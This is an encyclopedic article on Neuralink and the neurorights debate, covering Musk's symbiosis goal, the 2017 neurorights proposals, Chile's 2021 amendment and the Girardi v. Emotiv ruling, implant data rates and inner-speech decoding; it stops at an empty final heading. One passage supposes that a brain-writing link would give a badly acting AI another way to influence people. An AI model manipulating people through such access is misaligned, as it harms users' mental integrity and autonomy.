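# Neuralink and the debate over neurorights and mental privacy

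## Neuralink's founding aim and the first neurorights proposals, 2016 to 2020

Neuralink is an American company that develops a brain implant for people with paralysis. Elon Musk and a small group of engineers and scientists founded it in 2016, and the public first heard of it in 2017. Its implant is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that measures brain activity and turns it into commands or other output for a machine. Musk's long-term aim is what he calls symbiosis with AI, a fast link between human brains and AI that would let people keep pace with it.

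In 2017, two groups of scholars published the papers that started the debate over neurorights, which are proposed human or legal rights that would protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. Chile amended its constitution along these lines in 2021, and several US states have since passed laws on brain data. Nearly all of these arguments and laws predate any implant that a healthy person could buy, so it is unclear how they would apply to one, especially one linked to AI.

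### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Neurons communicate by electrical signals, which a BCI can pick up from inside or outside the skull. An implant needs surgery, but its electrodes sit close to individual neurons. A scalp headset uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the combined activity of many neurons after the skull has blurred it. In both cases, a statistical model trained on earlier recordings then decodes the signals to infer what the person intends, says inwardly, sees or feels. For example, a model can use signals from electrodes in the motor cortex to infer the arm movement that a completely paralysed person wants to make (Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, *Mental privacy*, 2025). Headsets allow coarser inferences, such as whether the wearer is attentive or relaxed, and their accuracy varies considerably from person to person.

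The information from such measurements is called neural data, though laws differ on which activity and which uses the term covers. Implants fall under medical rules because they require neurosurgery. Most headsets are consumer neurotechnology, which companies sell directly to the public. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste point out that consumer neurotechnology faces hardly any specific regulation.

Everything described so far involves reading brain activity. Some devices also write, meaning that they stimulate neurons to change what the brain does, as doctors already do when they treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation. Reading threatens mental privacy, a person's control over whether others can learn the contents of their mind, while writing threatens mental integrity, the protection against unauthorised and harmful interference with brain activity or mental states.

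### Musk's case for symbiosis

Musk expects AI to overtake people at one task after another. He argues that people are limited by their output, because they take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly by speaking or typing. In a talk in Dubai in February 2017, he put typing on a phone at about ten bits per second and a computer's rate at a trillion. He thinks a direct link to the brain would remove this limit and let people work with AI instead of losing their place to it. *Developing Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (Cussins, 2017) reported that Musk saw a "high bandwidth interface to the brain" as a way to help with both AI safety and human relevance. At Neuralink's first public presentation, in July 2019, he added that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that an implant would give them the option of going along with it.

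It is doubtful that a faster link would keep people relevant. Faster output helps only if what the person sends still adds something, and if the AI does most of the thinking, the link may just let the person approve its suggestions sooner. The safety claim looks even weaker, because bandwidth alone does not stop an AI from acting badly, and a link that can write to the brain would give such an AI another way to influence people.

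Neuralink offers patients only control of a computer, and only to paralysed people in clinical trials. It put its first implant into a human in January 2024. Musk wants to help such people, but according to Fortune he regards that as a first step towards a device that gives able-bodied people new powers. *A skeptic's take on Neuralink and other consumer neurotech* (Wexler, 2021) quoted his description of the implant as a "Fitbit in your skull with tiny wires" and predicted that no merger of mind and machine would come soon. The medical product can succeed without bringing the larger promise any closer, so its success would not be evidence that the promise will be met.

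### The two founding texts of 2017

In April 2017 Ienca and Andorno, in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argued that existing human rights might not cover what neurotechnology makes possible. Their evidence came largely from brain scanners and from consumer headsets made by firms such as Emotiv and NeuroSky. In one experiment they cite, volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers inferred the choice from scans with 70% accuracy, where guessing would have given 50%. That is a long way from reading thoughts, as they accept, but they wanted the law to prepare early. They proposed four rights:

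- **Cognitive liberty** is the freedom to control one's own mental processes, including the freedom to refuse or to use technology that changes them. They took the idea from the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, but limited their own discussion to the right to refuse coercive uses.
- **Mental privacy** would protect any brain information that a device records, including signals outside the person's conscious control. It would also cover the neural activity itself, since the data and their source are hard to separate.
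- **Mental integrity** would protect against interference that meets three conditions: someone directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, does so without informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm.
- **Psychological continuity** would protect a person's identity, and the coherence of their habits, preferences and choices, from changes that third parties make without consent.

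The case for a right to psychological continuity is based on patients' experiences. In one study of deep brain stimulation, more than half of the participants described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, and one said "I feel like a robot". They had agreed to the operation, and nobody had attacked them.

Under the three conditions, an implant that a buyer freely accepts cannot breach mental integrity, however badly it turns out. Yet Ienca and Andorno also invoked mental integrity where patients had consented to stimulation that then did more harm than good. The two readings therefore give opposite results for a consumer implant that its buyer freely accepted but that proves harmful. Ienca and Andorno did not claim that the rights were absolute. They could imagine a court ordering a brain scan of someone suspected of a serious crime, and they left open whether such a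 scan would be more like a blood sample, which courts may compel, or a suspect's testimony, which they may not.

*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), published in *Nature* in November 2017, made the word "neurorights" widely known. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and Sara Goering, a philosopher at the University of Washington, wrote it with 25 co-authors after a meeting they organised at Columbia that May. The meeting brought together neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers, including people from Google and from Kernel, a neurotechnology start-up. The paper opens with an imagined trial in which a paralysed man moves a robotic arm through a chip in his brain. One day, when he is annoyed with the research team, the robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for what he says must have been a malfunction,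 but wonders whether his frustration played a part.

"Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI" lists privacy and consent first. It proposes that neural data stay private unless a person explicitly opts in to sharing, and that its sale be strictly limited, much as organ sales are banned. These limits would also restrict people from accepting money to have neural activity written into their brains.

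Under agency and identity, they warned that a device with an "auto-complete" function might act before its user has quite decided, so that people struggle to see the action as their own. This concern applies directly to Musk's plan, because auto-complete is an obvious way to make output faster. As a remedy, they proposed writing neurorights into international treaties and drawing up a convention that lists prohibited uses. On augmentation, they asked for guidelines on which enhancing technologies people may use and in what settings, with stringent rules for the military. Their last priority was bias, which they wanted to counter by giving likely users, especially marginalised ones, a say in design.

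### From four priorities to five neurorights

Yuste later turned the four priorities into five rights, splitting agency from identity. He has said that the Manhattan Project inspired him, because physicists who built nuclear weapons also took part in regulating them. The campaign began as an initiative and became the Neurorights Foundation, which he runs with the human rights lawyer Jared Genser. The Neurorights Foundation lists the five as follows:

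- **Mental privacy:** people can keep data about their mental activity from unwanted disclosure.
- **Identity:** people can control their mental integrity and sense of self.
- **Agency:** people have freedom of thought and the free will to choose their own actions.
- **Fair access to mental augmentation:** guidelines ensure a just distribution of the benefits of neurotechnology.
- **Protection from algorithmic bias:** people have protection from biases that technologies insert or amplify.

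Two changes of wording matter for an implant with a link to AI. The augmentation priority was mainly a call for limits in 2017, but as a neuroright it became a promise of access. The identity right also changed. The version in SharpBrains' *Will these five NeuroRights help harness emerging neurotechnologies for the common good?* (2020) would have prohibited technology from "blurring the line" between a person's internal processing and external inputs. Taken literally, that forbids symbiosis with AI, which is meant to blur that line. The present version protects a person's control over their sense of self, which someone could exercise by choosing to merge with AI.

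Yuste attributes his concern to an experiment from his own laboratory. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick a spout when they saw moving bars on a screen, and to hold back when the bars ran at right angles to the first set. Neurons in the animals' visual cortex carried added proteins that made them glow when active and fire under laser light. The team could therefore see which cells, about 14 on average, responded together to the "lick" image, and used a statistical model to identify those most able to activate the rest.

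Six mice were scored on their correct licks minus their mistaken ones. When the screen showed a faint image, stimulating these trigger cells raised the score from 58% to 83%. The team then stimulated two trigger cells while the screen showed only grey. The whole group of neurons fired in about 5% of attempts, and in those attempts the mice scored 71%, compared with 18% when only part of the group fired.

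Yuste told The Japan Times (2021) that his team could make a mouse see something that was not there, "as if it were a puppet". He told Coda Story that the mice behaved exactly as they did when they saw the real image, and recalled lying awake that night thinking that people would be able to do this to each other. His description fits the successful trials but omits the roughly 95% of attempts that did not recall the full group of neurons. The licking shows that stimulation replaced the image as a trigger for behaviour, but a mouse cannot report what it sees, so the perception is inferred. The method also needed light-sensitive neurons, a window in the skull and a head held still. The experiment is good evidence that writing to a brain can steer a trained action, but it gives little indication of when anyone could do this to a person. Genser himself told Coda Story that implanting images in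 human brains is still far off.

### How Neuralink became the usual example

The *Nature* article mentions Neuralink once, alongside Kernel, as one of more than a dozen companies investing in devices that both read and write brain activity. Yuste and Goering estimated the whole industry's spending at $100 million a year. They also thought that devices for the general consumer market would have to be non-invasive, which would exclude implants. A press account carried by Medical Xpress (2017) simplified this to a brain implant industry worth $100 million and led by Kernel and Neuralink.

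Musk's fame also brought Neuralink much of its attention. Fortune noted that other researchers' monkeys had moved robotic arms, a harder task than the game of Pong that Neuralink's monkey played, but that a video of the harder feat drew far fewer than the 5.7 million views of Neuralink's. The Spanish magazine Telos listed Musk's announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared human trials among four stories that had brought neurorights into the media. The company's conduct made it a more useful example. An interviewee in The Naked Scientists' *Ramping up brain chip regulations* said that many neurotechnology firms were setting up ethics committees or guidelines, but that Neuralink was not.

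Fadel (2024), in *Developments in brain implants for humans revive reminders of neurorights*, interviewed Yuste in the week of Neuralink's first human implant. Yuste said that when neurotechnology is used in the clinic, "then we're good", because the FDA and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, cover it. He worried that the same methods could decode the thoughts of someone who is not paralysed. In Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*, he called non-invasive commercial devices the place "where the battle is going to get fought". An implant for healthy buyers would fit neither category well, because it would need surgery, like a medical device, but its maker might use the data as a consumer company would.

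### Cognitive liberty and the pressure to enhance

Cognitive liberty supports Musk's customers at least as much as his critics, though people often cite it against Neuralink. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who coined the term, meant that people should be free to refuse technology that acts on the brain, and also free to use it if they harm no one else by doing so. On that view, an adult who understands the risks may have an implant that connects to AI, and a state needs a reason beyond dislike of the idea to ban it. Yuste does not oppose augmentation either. He told Coda Story that he expects people to become "hybrid", with part of their processing done in connected devices, and to do something like a web search mentally.

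People might not stay free to refuse an implant. If implants make some people markedly better at their work, employers and armies will want those people, and anyone who declines will fall behind without having been forced to do anything. Yuste and Goering expected this kind of pressure to change social norms and create new forms of discrimination. They could easily imagine an "augmentation arms race", having heard staff at US defence and intelligence research agencies discuss mental enhancement for soldiers and analysts. The pressure would be stronger still if Musk is right that people without a fast link to AI will become irrelevant, because refusing the link would then mean accepting irrelevance. Ienca and Andorno's right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology offers little help here, because a competitive labour market is not coercion in the ordinary legal sense.

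Fair access to augmentation addresses only part of this problem. It would help people who want an implant but cannot afford one, and so reduce the danger of two classes of people. But it could make matters worse for people who do not want one, because going without becomes a greater disadvantage as more people get implants.

Defenders of free choice can reply that competition already pushes people into long degrees and smartphones, and that the law does not treat those choices as unfree. The comparison is fair up to a point, but giving up a phone is easier than reversing brain surgery. Yuste and Goering warned that outright bans could drive a technology underground, and they preferred to limit the settings in which people may use enhancements. A rule barring employers from requiring implants or asking about them would fit that approach. It would protect people who refuse an implant and leave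 others free to get one, though employers could still reward faster workers.

The pressure argument assumes that implants will improve healthy minds enough to matter, and the early evidence for that was thin. Scientific American cites one finding, from 2017, that electrical stimulation of the hippocampus could improve memory. Wexler, who had co-signed the *Nature* article, doubted in 2021 that the companies' promises would come true soon. Emma Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, still treat autonomy and inequality as real concerns for implants that enhance cognition. If the doubters are right, regulators have time to settle the matter before anyone feels the pressure. Musk's case for buying an implant would also be weaker, because it depends on the same improvement.

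## Chile's constitutional amendment, its first court case and the dispute over new rights

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Senator Guido Girardi led the effort, and many of the ideas came from Yuste, who had lectured at the Congreso del Futuro, a science conference in Chile. Yuste expected other countries to copy the amendment, as they had copied Chile's food labels.

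Girardi and four other senators, from both left and right, proposed the amendment in October 2020. Their motion, which appears in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), featured Neuralink prominently. It described the company's demonstration that August, in which an implant wirelessly recorded a pig's neural activity as the animal moved around its pen. It also listed Musk's stated aims of storing memories outside the body and making people more intelligent by implanting AI in their brains. The senators took the demonstration as evidence that companies could now read neural activity. They cited a newspaper article for this, although its headline, which translates as "Neuroscience still knows the brain better than Elon Musk", was more skeptical.

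Yuste told the Senate committee that nobody was yet selling a neurotechnology product that worried him. He was concerned that only consumer law, which offers minimal protection, would cover a device that connected a brain to a computer. He wanted the amendment and a companion bill to bring such devices under medical rules, with consent as strict as for an organ transplant. He also suggested distributing cognitive augmentation by medical need, with a waiting list if there was not enough for everyone. Healthy people who wanted an implant to keep up with AI would then be near the end of the list.

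### What the amendment requires, and what it leaves to later laws

The first draft barred any authority or individual from using technology to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's integrity without due consent. María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector at the Universidad Católica del Maule, pointed out that this would let someone disturb a person's integrity with that person's consent. Paulina Ramos, a bioethics lawyer, asked why the clause belonged in Article 19, number 1, which covers the right to life and integrity, rather than in number 4, which protects privacy. The lawyer Ciro Colombara answered that privacy would not cover writing to the brain, which could change what people want and so take away their ability to decide for themselves.

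The Senate approved the proposal in general terms in December 2020, with 37 votes in favour. The government then offered a replacement text that did not mention the brain. Girardi, by contrast, proposed a right to "cerebral inviolability", under which anyone who accessed, recorded or altered neural activity would need both a legal basis and consent. He also wanted an explicit right to mental privacy and to the protection of neural data. In April 2021 the committee settled on a compromise that Yuste supported.

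The final text requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect life and physical and psychological integrity. Legislation will set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for its use on people, and "must especially safeguard brain activity, as well as the information coming from it". Under the committee's version, lawmakers would only have had to aim for such protection.

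The amendment is mainly an instruction to the legislature. It does not define brain activity, prohibit any particular use or set a penalty, and it does not mention consent, which both Girardi's text and the first draft had required. The senators expected the companion bill to fill these gaps by giving neural data a legal status like that of organs. The Senate approved that bill too and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies (*Cognitive frontiers*, 2025). *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) reports that the deputies were still considering it in early 2024. The judges therefore had no detailed law to apply when they decided the first court case in 2023.

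### Girardi v. Emotiv

The San Francisco company Emotiv sells a wireless EEG headband called Insight. Girardi bought one from its website and received it in March 2022. To use it, he had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and install its software, and he accepted the company's terms at both steps. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings. He recorded his brain activity anyway, and Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues point out that the terms also gave Emotiv a perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide licence over the recorded data.

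Girardi filed a *recurso de protección*, an action that lets people ask a court to protect certain constitutional rights. He relied on his rights to integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property. He argued that someone might identify him from the data, or hack, sell or reuse them without his permission. He also alleged that Emotiv had breached Chile's 1999 data protection law by not taking proper care of his data and by keeping brain data for research even after a user closed an account. He asked the court to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling the headset until it had done so, and delete his data.

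Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and had described only hypothetical risks common to any online service. It said that it followed the European Union's stricter data rules and stored users' identities separately from their recordings. It added that Girardi could have withdrawn his consent but had never asked to, and that he had not answered the company's emails. Emotiv also said that its research used only anonymised data, which Chilean law treats as statistics and does not protect.

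The Santiago Court of Appeals consulted the authorities. The Public Health Institute replied that the headset needed no health authorisation because it was not a medical product. The customs service said the headset needed a customs certificate, but it could find none. The court rejected Girardi's claim in May 2023.

On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) unanimously reversed that decision. The judges first addressed Emotiv's argument about anonymised data. Chile's law on research with human subjects requires express and informed consent, and they held that a company must obtain it before using a customer's recordings for research. Accepting the terms of sale was not enough, because the customer had to know and approve the specific purpose of the research.

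They also reasoned that the competent authority must examine a device like Insight before anyone may sell it, because the brain's electrical activity used to be wholly private and only doctors dealt with it. They found that Emotiv had violated the rights to integrity and privacy by selling the device without such a review and without "all the relevant authorisations". This result is strange, because the Public Health Institute had said that no health authorisation was necessary, and the only document the record showed to be missing was the customs certificate.

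Girardi won less than he asked for. The judges ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headset and make sure its sale and data handling complied with the law. They did not suspend sales or order specific changes to the privacy policy.

### How much the ruling owes to the amendment

| Source of law | Its part in the ruling |
|---|---|
| 2021 amendment | The judges called it a direct mandate of protection, but did not define what it protects |
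| Constitutional rights to integrity and privacy | The judges found a violation of both |
| Law on research with human subjects | It gave the judges their answer to Emotiv's argument about anonymised data |
| 1999 data protection law | Both parties relied on it, but the judges did not decide whether neural data are sensitive data |
| Health and customs rules | The missing certificate counted against Emotiv, and both authorities had to assess the headset |
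| Consumer law | The judges did not discuss it |

The amendment mattered most to the demand for a review before sale, because the judges cited no ordinary law requiring one for this headset. It mattered much less to research consent, which an older law already covered. The judges gave no separate reason for ordering deletion, so nobody can tell whether they would have ordered it without the amendment.

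The judges objected to selling the headset without a review and using data for research without specific consent. The terms "mental privacy" and "neurorights" do not appear in the judgment. Later accounts make the ruling sound bolder than it was. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, for example, wrote that the court ordered the data deleted because collecting it had violated mental privacy protections.

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues welcomed the result but thought the court had missed a chance to explain how the constitution protects neural data. They argued that it could have classed neural data as sensitive under the existing data law, much as European lawyers did with genetic data before any statute mentioned it. They also made a consumer-law argument that nobody had raised. If users must hand over rights to their brain data before they can use a headset they have bought, they are giving data in exchange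 for the "free" licence, and calling it free may mislead them.

### Are new rights necessary?

Part of this dispute had already come up in the Chilean Senate. Senator Francisco Huenchumilla reminded his colleagues that the constitution protected psychological integrity, and that courts in the United States and Colombia interpret old provisions to fit new circumstances. He urged the committee to consult professors of constitutional law, but still voted for the amendment. *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of legal reforms in the global South, describes the same division among scholars. Some value Chile's move for making protection of the mind a fundamental right, while others think that privacy, mental integrity and data protection could provide much of the protection needed.

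Bublitz is among the sharpest critics, even though Ienca and Andorno took the idea of cognitive liberty from him. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), he argued that the campaign's five rights would inflate the list of human rights and rested on too little legal scholarship. He wanted courts and lawmakers to develop existing rights instead. The worry about inflation is partly practical, because if one country adopts a special right to mental privacy, a company elsewhere can argue that the ordinary right to privacy never covered the mind.

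Other critics doubt that brain data are special. Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy* compares the risks to those of everyday online surveillance, and notes that even a browser history can be highly revealing. A surge in brain activity might mean fear or excitement, and an observer needs other information to tell which. On this view, a law that covers only brain data would leave out much of what companies use to infer people's thoughts, so it would be better to strengthen privacy law in general.

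Critics also complained that the Chilean wording is vague. It protects "brain activity", although most people want to protect thoughts and feelings, and another part of the same article already covers private life and personal data. Judges could read the new clause broadly, to include everything mental, or decide that neural data now fall outside the ordinary protection of personal data. Zhukoff (2026), in *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, reports that much of the literature regards the amendment as rushed and underdeveloped. She instead reads it as a way for a country that mostly imports neurotechnology to assert authority over foreign companies that can influence its people's minds. She concedes that a government could abuse the same authority to control what its citizens think.

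Yuste told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that some of the criticism was "poorly informed". He and Szoszkiewicz reply more fully that neural signals include involuntary and subconscious activity, so people can reveal things about themselves that they do not know. People cannot control which signals an electrode picks up, whereas they can decide what to type into a search engine. They also argue that freedom of thought, which human rights law treats as absolute, should extend to data from which others can infer thoughts.

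Counting every EEG recording as thought is risky. Governments may restrict privacy for good reasons, but freedom of thought is an absolute right, which they may never restrict. The court-ordered scans that Ienca and Andorno could imagine would therefore be banned, and judges would soon come under pressure to invent exceptions. Those exceptions might then weaken freedom of thought in cases that have nothing to do with neurotechnology.

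Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues make a more practical case for new rules. Data protection law generally applies only when someone can link data to a particular person. Recordings that are anonymous today may become identifiable as methods improve, and may reveal things that nobody could extract when the user agreed to share them. The law also covers individual pieces of data more fully than what a company infers from them. Both objections are serious, but a better data protection law could meet them without a new human right.

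Colombara's point about changing what someone wants is harder to answer with data law, because a device could influence its user without revealing anything to anyone. Even so, Chile's constitution already protected psychological integrity before 2021. The country lacked a law specifying which kinds of stimulation are allowed and who is responsible when one goes wrong. The two sides are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste themselves now propose strengthening existing data protection, and they mention regulating all neurotechnology as medical devices as one practical option.

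### What international bodies decided

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It applies existing human rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, to neurotechnology rather than adopting Yuste's five new rights. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor staff. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind governments, so a user could cite it in court only to support a claim under national law.

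Other UN advice has also mostly relied on existing human rights rather than new ones. An advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council recommended authoritative interpretations of how existing treaties protect freedom of thought and the mental integrity of people with disabilities. The UN's special rapporteur on privacy asked states to pass specific laws on neurotechnology and neural data, which they can do without recognising a new human right.

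In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that regulators should look beyond individual data to the whole system of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. Such a system can infer a user's mental state, respond to it and measure the effect. The group accepts that these abilities remain uneven and wants regulation to be proportionate to them. This concern fits an AI-linked implant better than the Emotiv ruling does, because a user could approve every recording and still not notice the system gradually shaping their choices.

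### What a Chilean user of an implant could claim

Neuralink does not sell its implant to the public, so any Chilean case against it is hypothetical for now. A Chilean whose implant sent recordings to a company's cloud could bring the same action as Girardi, asking a court to order the company to delete the recordings and the authorities to examine the device. They could also object if the company relied on its terms of sale to use the recordings for research. The Emotiv ruling would help, but Chilean judgments bind only the parties to the case, and another panel might read the amendment more narrowly.

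A participant in a Chilean clinical trial would have stronger protection than someone who buys a device. The research law that the Supreme Court of Chile applied requires signed consent, which researchers must obtain again if the terms of the study change significantly, and lets participants withdraw at any time without penalty. Buyers' protection will depend largely on a stricter data protection law that Congress passed in 2024. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 and creates an agency that can fine companies.

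AI makes the outcome harder to predict. A company might train its decoder on a user's recordings and call this product improvement, but the Emotiv ruling dealt only with scientific research. The deletion order covered information in Emotiv's cloud, and it is unclear whether a similar order would cover a model already trained on the recordings. If it did, a user who won the case might no longer be able to use the implant.

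A user whose implant changed their moods or decisions could claim a violation of psychological integrity. The company would reply that the user had agreed to the stimulation, and judges would have to decide how much that agreement counts, because the amendment does not mention consent. A healthy person who wanted an implant but could not afford one would have no claim under the amendment, because the final text omits fair access to augmentation.

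## What Neuralink's implant records, what can be decoded and how it could be attacked, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic American, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023), the study he joined was designed to test the safety and initial effectiveness of the N1 implant, the surgical robot that places it, and an app for controlling a computer. The implant later partly retracted from his brain, as Popular Science's *Neuralink seeks its next brain implant volunteer* noted, which left fewer working electrodes. Neuralink rewrote the software that interprets the signals and reported that Arbaugh then controlled a cursor better than before, at up to 8 bits per second, close to Musk's figure for typing on a phone. This suggests that better software can extract more information from a poorer recording,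 which also matters for privacy.

By November 2026, Neuralink counted more than 30 participants. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists one active trial in which people with quadriplegia control a computer and a robotic arm, and another meant to decode words for people with severe speech impairments. The implants in both trials record brain activity. A planned third trial is meant to restore some vision to people with severe visual impairment, and its implant would have to stimulate the brain.

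On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence for an application to sell a device. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reported that the trial will study people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, pointed out that the announcement did not specify how many people would take part or for how long, and that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant.

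Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the device has proved consistently safe. LINK can provide only part of that proof, because a serious surgical risk that someone with ALS may accept to keep communicating may be too high for a healthy buyer who can already speak and type.

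The published evidence on safety is also limited. Neuralink described an early version of its system, tested in rats, in a 2019 journal article, but much of what the public knows about its human trials comes from company announcements. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that the evidence on implanted BCIs in general came from small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, with incomplete long-term monitoring and little data on removed devices. Tu advised against treating any design as generally safe.

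### From the electrode to the app

The implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. Its chip measures the voltage at each electrode 20,000 times a second and records each measurement as a 10-bit number. Each electrode therefore produces 200,000 bits a second, and all 1,024 produce about 205 million. Neuralink says the implant's radio can carry about one million bits a second, which is enough for the complete signal from only about five electrodes.

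Neuralink published these figures in a public challenge to find better compression. It released an hour of recordings from a monkey playing a video game and asked for a method that would shrink them more than 200-fold without losing any data. The method had to work within a millisecond and use less than 10 milliwatts, including the radio. Ordinary zip compression shrinks the recordings 2.2-fold, and a purpose-built method shrinks them about 3.5-fold. Heat makes it hard to use a more powerful radio instead. imec, a Belgian research institute that designs chips for such implants, explains that sending more data takes more power and produces more heat, and that even a small rise in temperature can permanently damage neurons.

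An implant that uses all its electrodes therefore has to discard most of the signal before sending the rest. One common method keeps only the spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. If the chip counted the spikes at each of its 1,024 electrodes 50 times a second and used 4 bits for each count, it would send about 205,000 bits a second, a thousandth of the original rate.

| Data | Bits per second | Amount in 24 hours |
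|---|---|---|
| Every measurement from all electrodes | 205 million | 2.2 terabytes |
| The same after zip compression | 93 million | 1 terabyte |
| The most the radio can send | 1 million | 11 gigabytes |
| Spike counts, in the example above | 0.2 million | 2.2 gigabytes |

No future AI can analyse data that the chip discards. But discarding so much protects privacy less than one might expect, because researchers have decoded speech from much the same kind of reduced data. A company could also store years of spike counts cheaply. An implant could still send some raw recordings out by radio, one short clip at a time. The monkey data consist of hundreds of such clips, each lasting a few seconds.

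Once the signals reach the app, a decoder turns them into cursor movements or words. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) list the processed signals, the trained decoder and its output as things to protect, along with the recordings. They cite general machine-learning research in which attackers reconstructed training data, or sensitive facts about it, from a model alone. Removing names may not help much, since patterns that come from the structure of someone's brain can identify that person again. The researchers propose that a system keep only what its task requires, so that an implant for moving a cursor would not build a psychological profile of its user.

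### Decoding inner speech

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a Stanford-led study published in *Cell* in August 2025, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested how much a speech implant might pick up that its user never meant to say. The four participants, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke, had between 128 and 384 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes were connected by cable and came from a manufacturer other than Neuralink.

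Users of speech BCIs normally have to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with paralysis. Researchers tested whether imagining speech would be enough. Using seven short words, they found that imagined speech, listening and silent reading all produced a weaker version of the activity produced by attempted speech. For one participant, a simple decoder correctly identified 98% of the words she tried to say aloud and 73% of those she only imagined saying, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

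Three participants then imagined whole sentences shown on a screen while a decoder transcribed them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The decoders were trained on up to an hour of imagined speech, along with earlier recordings of attempted speech.

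These participants were cooperating, so the researchers also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One woman had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the directions from her speech area while she waited, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. As a check, they gave her a single arrow, and then a drawing of three lines to copy, neither of which should need words. They could no longer decode the directions, although her hand made similar movements. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

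In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoder produced rising numbers as they counted. The decoder also found more words when the researchers asked people to think of something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, than when people tried to clear their minds. But most of that output was gibberish, and the team never recovered complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

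The team also tested two ways to keep inner speech private:

- **Training the decoder to ignore it.** Imagining a word and trying to say it differ in a signal that reflects the intention to move. The researchers labelled imagined sentences as silence during training, and the decoder then largely ignored them while still transcribing attempted speech. They tested this only on stored recordings.
- **Locking the decoder with a keyword.** A system for imagined speech stayed off until the user thought of a particular phrase. In live tests with one participant, it correctly judged whether she had done so 98.75% of the time. The reported margin of error fits a single mistake in 80 trials, which is impressive for an experiment but could mean frequent mistakes in a device that someone uses all day.

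Both methods control what the decoder puts out, but the implant still records the activity behind inner speech, and anyone who holds the recordings could run a different decoder on them. Training that decoder would require examples of the user's speech, which a speech implant also needs in order to work. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined speech better than chance, so examples a user provides for the implant could also help someone decode their inner speech against their wishes.

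### How close this comes to mind reading

Yuste presented the study as a reason for urgent legislation. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (2025), he wrote that the researchers could "detect 125,000 imagined words with 74% precision". The 74% figure was the best result with the large vocabulary, and in the worst case the error rate was above 50%. The 125,000 figure was the number of words the decoder could choose from, not the number participants imagined. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the results were an initial proof of concept and not good enough for a conversation, though newer unpublished work had improved the speed and accuracy.

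Yuste demanded protection for neural data from consumer products. The study supports that demand only indirectly, because its participants had implants, not headsets. It is much better evidence about implants, though the implant's location in the brain matters. One participant also had electrodes in the area that controls the hand, and the researchers dropped these from the speech analysis because they carried too little information about the words. An implant used to move a cursor may therefore reveal little inner speech, while one placed for speech could reveal some.

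Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) report in *From Neurons to Conversation* that decoders often become less accurate over time, need recalibration and transfer poorly from one person to another. These limits make it unlikely for now that anyone could secretly decode a stranger's thoughts. A company whose customers regularly recalibrate their implants would not have the same difficulty.

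Khajehnejad and colleagues raise a further problem, which a link to AI would make worse. Speech decoders use language models to turn uncertain signals into likely sentences, and the model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain. The more fluent the result, the harder it is to tell what the user contributed. People could then mistake a sentence the user never thought for a private thought. This could do harm even when real mind reading is impossible, and it would be especially dangerous if an employer or a court took the sentence as evidence.

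### Who controls a participant's recordings

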